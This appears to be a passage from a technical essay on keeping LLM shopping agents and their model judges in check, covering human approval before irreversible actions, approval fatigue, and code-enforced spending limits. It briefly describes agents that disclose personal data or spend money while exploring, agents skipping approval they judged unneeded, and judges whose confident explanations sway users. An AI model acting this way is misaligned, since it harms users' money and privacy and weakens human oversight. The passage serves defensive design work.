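Suppose the shopping agent follows a link that it expects to lead to one-terabyte disks. If the link leads to printers, the agent sees them and goes back. But if it leads to a "1 TB disk case" and the judge mistakes the case for a disk, seeing the real page won't correct the mistake. The judge would also rate the cart and the order confirmation highly. A different judge or a check on the product category might catch the error, but having the same judge look again probably won't.

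A predictor can also repeat its mistakes. Khattar and colleagues' robot took a new observation after every five control steps, yet the number of attempts with at least two missed safety violations rose with the number of candidates. Each observation corrected the robot's starting point, but the simulator made the same kind of error about the next action. To fix this, an agent would have to learn from the difference between what it predicted and what it observed.

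Replanning usually goes with a short horizon, so the judge has to rate more unfinished work, where it is less accurate, and the agent may miss consequences that appear several steps later. Replanning after seeing an action's result is also too late if the action can't be undone. Mendes and Ritter warn that an agent that explores real sites widely and has a user's personal data or payment details may disclose the data or spend money while it is only gathering information. Language Agent Tree Search had to click "Buy Now" during its search to find out whether the purchase was right, but their agent did not.

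### Asking a person before irreversible steps

An agent can ask the user for approval before placing an order, sending a message or deleting a file. The user knows what they wanted, so their answer can correct a judge that consistently misreads the goal.

A person may also share fewer errors with a model judge than another model would. Kohli estimated that ten human labels on the same sentence tasks were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This supports adding a person to check a judge only indirectly, because it reflects how much people's errors overlap with one another's, not with the models'.

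Asking the user to approve an action helps only if the user can see the judge's error in what the agent shows. Suppose the judge mistakes an empty case for a 1 TB disk. A request that reads "Order 1 TB disk, $49?" repeats the mistake, while the real cart, with the full product name and photograph, gives the user a chance to notice it. A predicted outcome is less useful because it may contain the same error, and a confident explanation from the judge could persuade the user to overlook it.

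Other errors are hard to see at the moment of approval. A support manager can confirm that a refund is for the right amount without knowing whether the customer would have preferred a replacement. Someone approving a change to a large program may not be able to tell what it will break. In these cases the person is also judging a prediction, and may do no better than the model.

If the agent decides which actions need approval, it won't ask before clicking "Save" when it wrongly believes that "Save" doesn't submit the form. A developer can instead require approval outside the agent, for example by configuring the payment system to refuse any order the user hasn't confirmed.

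The main drawback of asking users to approve each order is the attention it takes. If 2% of proposed orders are wrong, a user reads about 50 requests for each error. A user who catches 90% of the errors reduces the rate to 0.2%, but after many correct requests they may start approving without reading. Experiments would measure how much of this protection lasts by varying what the agent shows and how often it asks. Agreement rates between judges and people on finished tasks don't measure this, because those people had time to examine the whole record.

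### Can the user still ask for anything?

Adding judges and looking again both work with any goal text, so a user can write a new goal without adding labels or code. But neither method corrects a mistake that all the models make about that text. Self-taught lookahead is almost as flexible, since it needs only a set of tasks and an environment to explore. However, Mendes and Ritter trained and tested it on the same kinds of task, so an unusual goal might require another round of exploration.

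A quantilizer also accepts any goal text, but it restricts the outcomes the agent is likely to achieve. If a user told it to count the grains of sand on Boracay, it would find few useful plans among the things people ordinarily do, so it might not get very far.

Tuned selection needs examples with known true values, and a setting tuned for one goal may not suit another. The right amount of selection for buying disks may be too much for answering support tickets, where the judge has access to less of what matters. Checks restrict the goal more directly, because they cover only the parts that a program can measure. Replacing "a disk that will last" with "a disk with a five-year warranty" makes the goal checkable but also changes it.

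Human approval allows the widest range of goals, including some that the user can recognise but not describe. But the user can't review thousands of candidates, so the judge still selects the few that the user sees. If the judge discards the only good plan, the user can reject the remaining plans but can't recover the good one.

A developer can combine these remedies by describing most of the goal in words and using code to limit spending, deletion and messages. The judge then guides ordinary choices, where its mistakes may waste time or produce a poor result. The limits in code prevent only the harms that someone anticipated and included.
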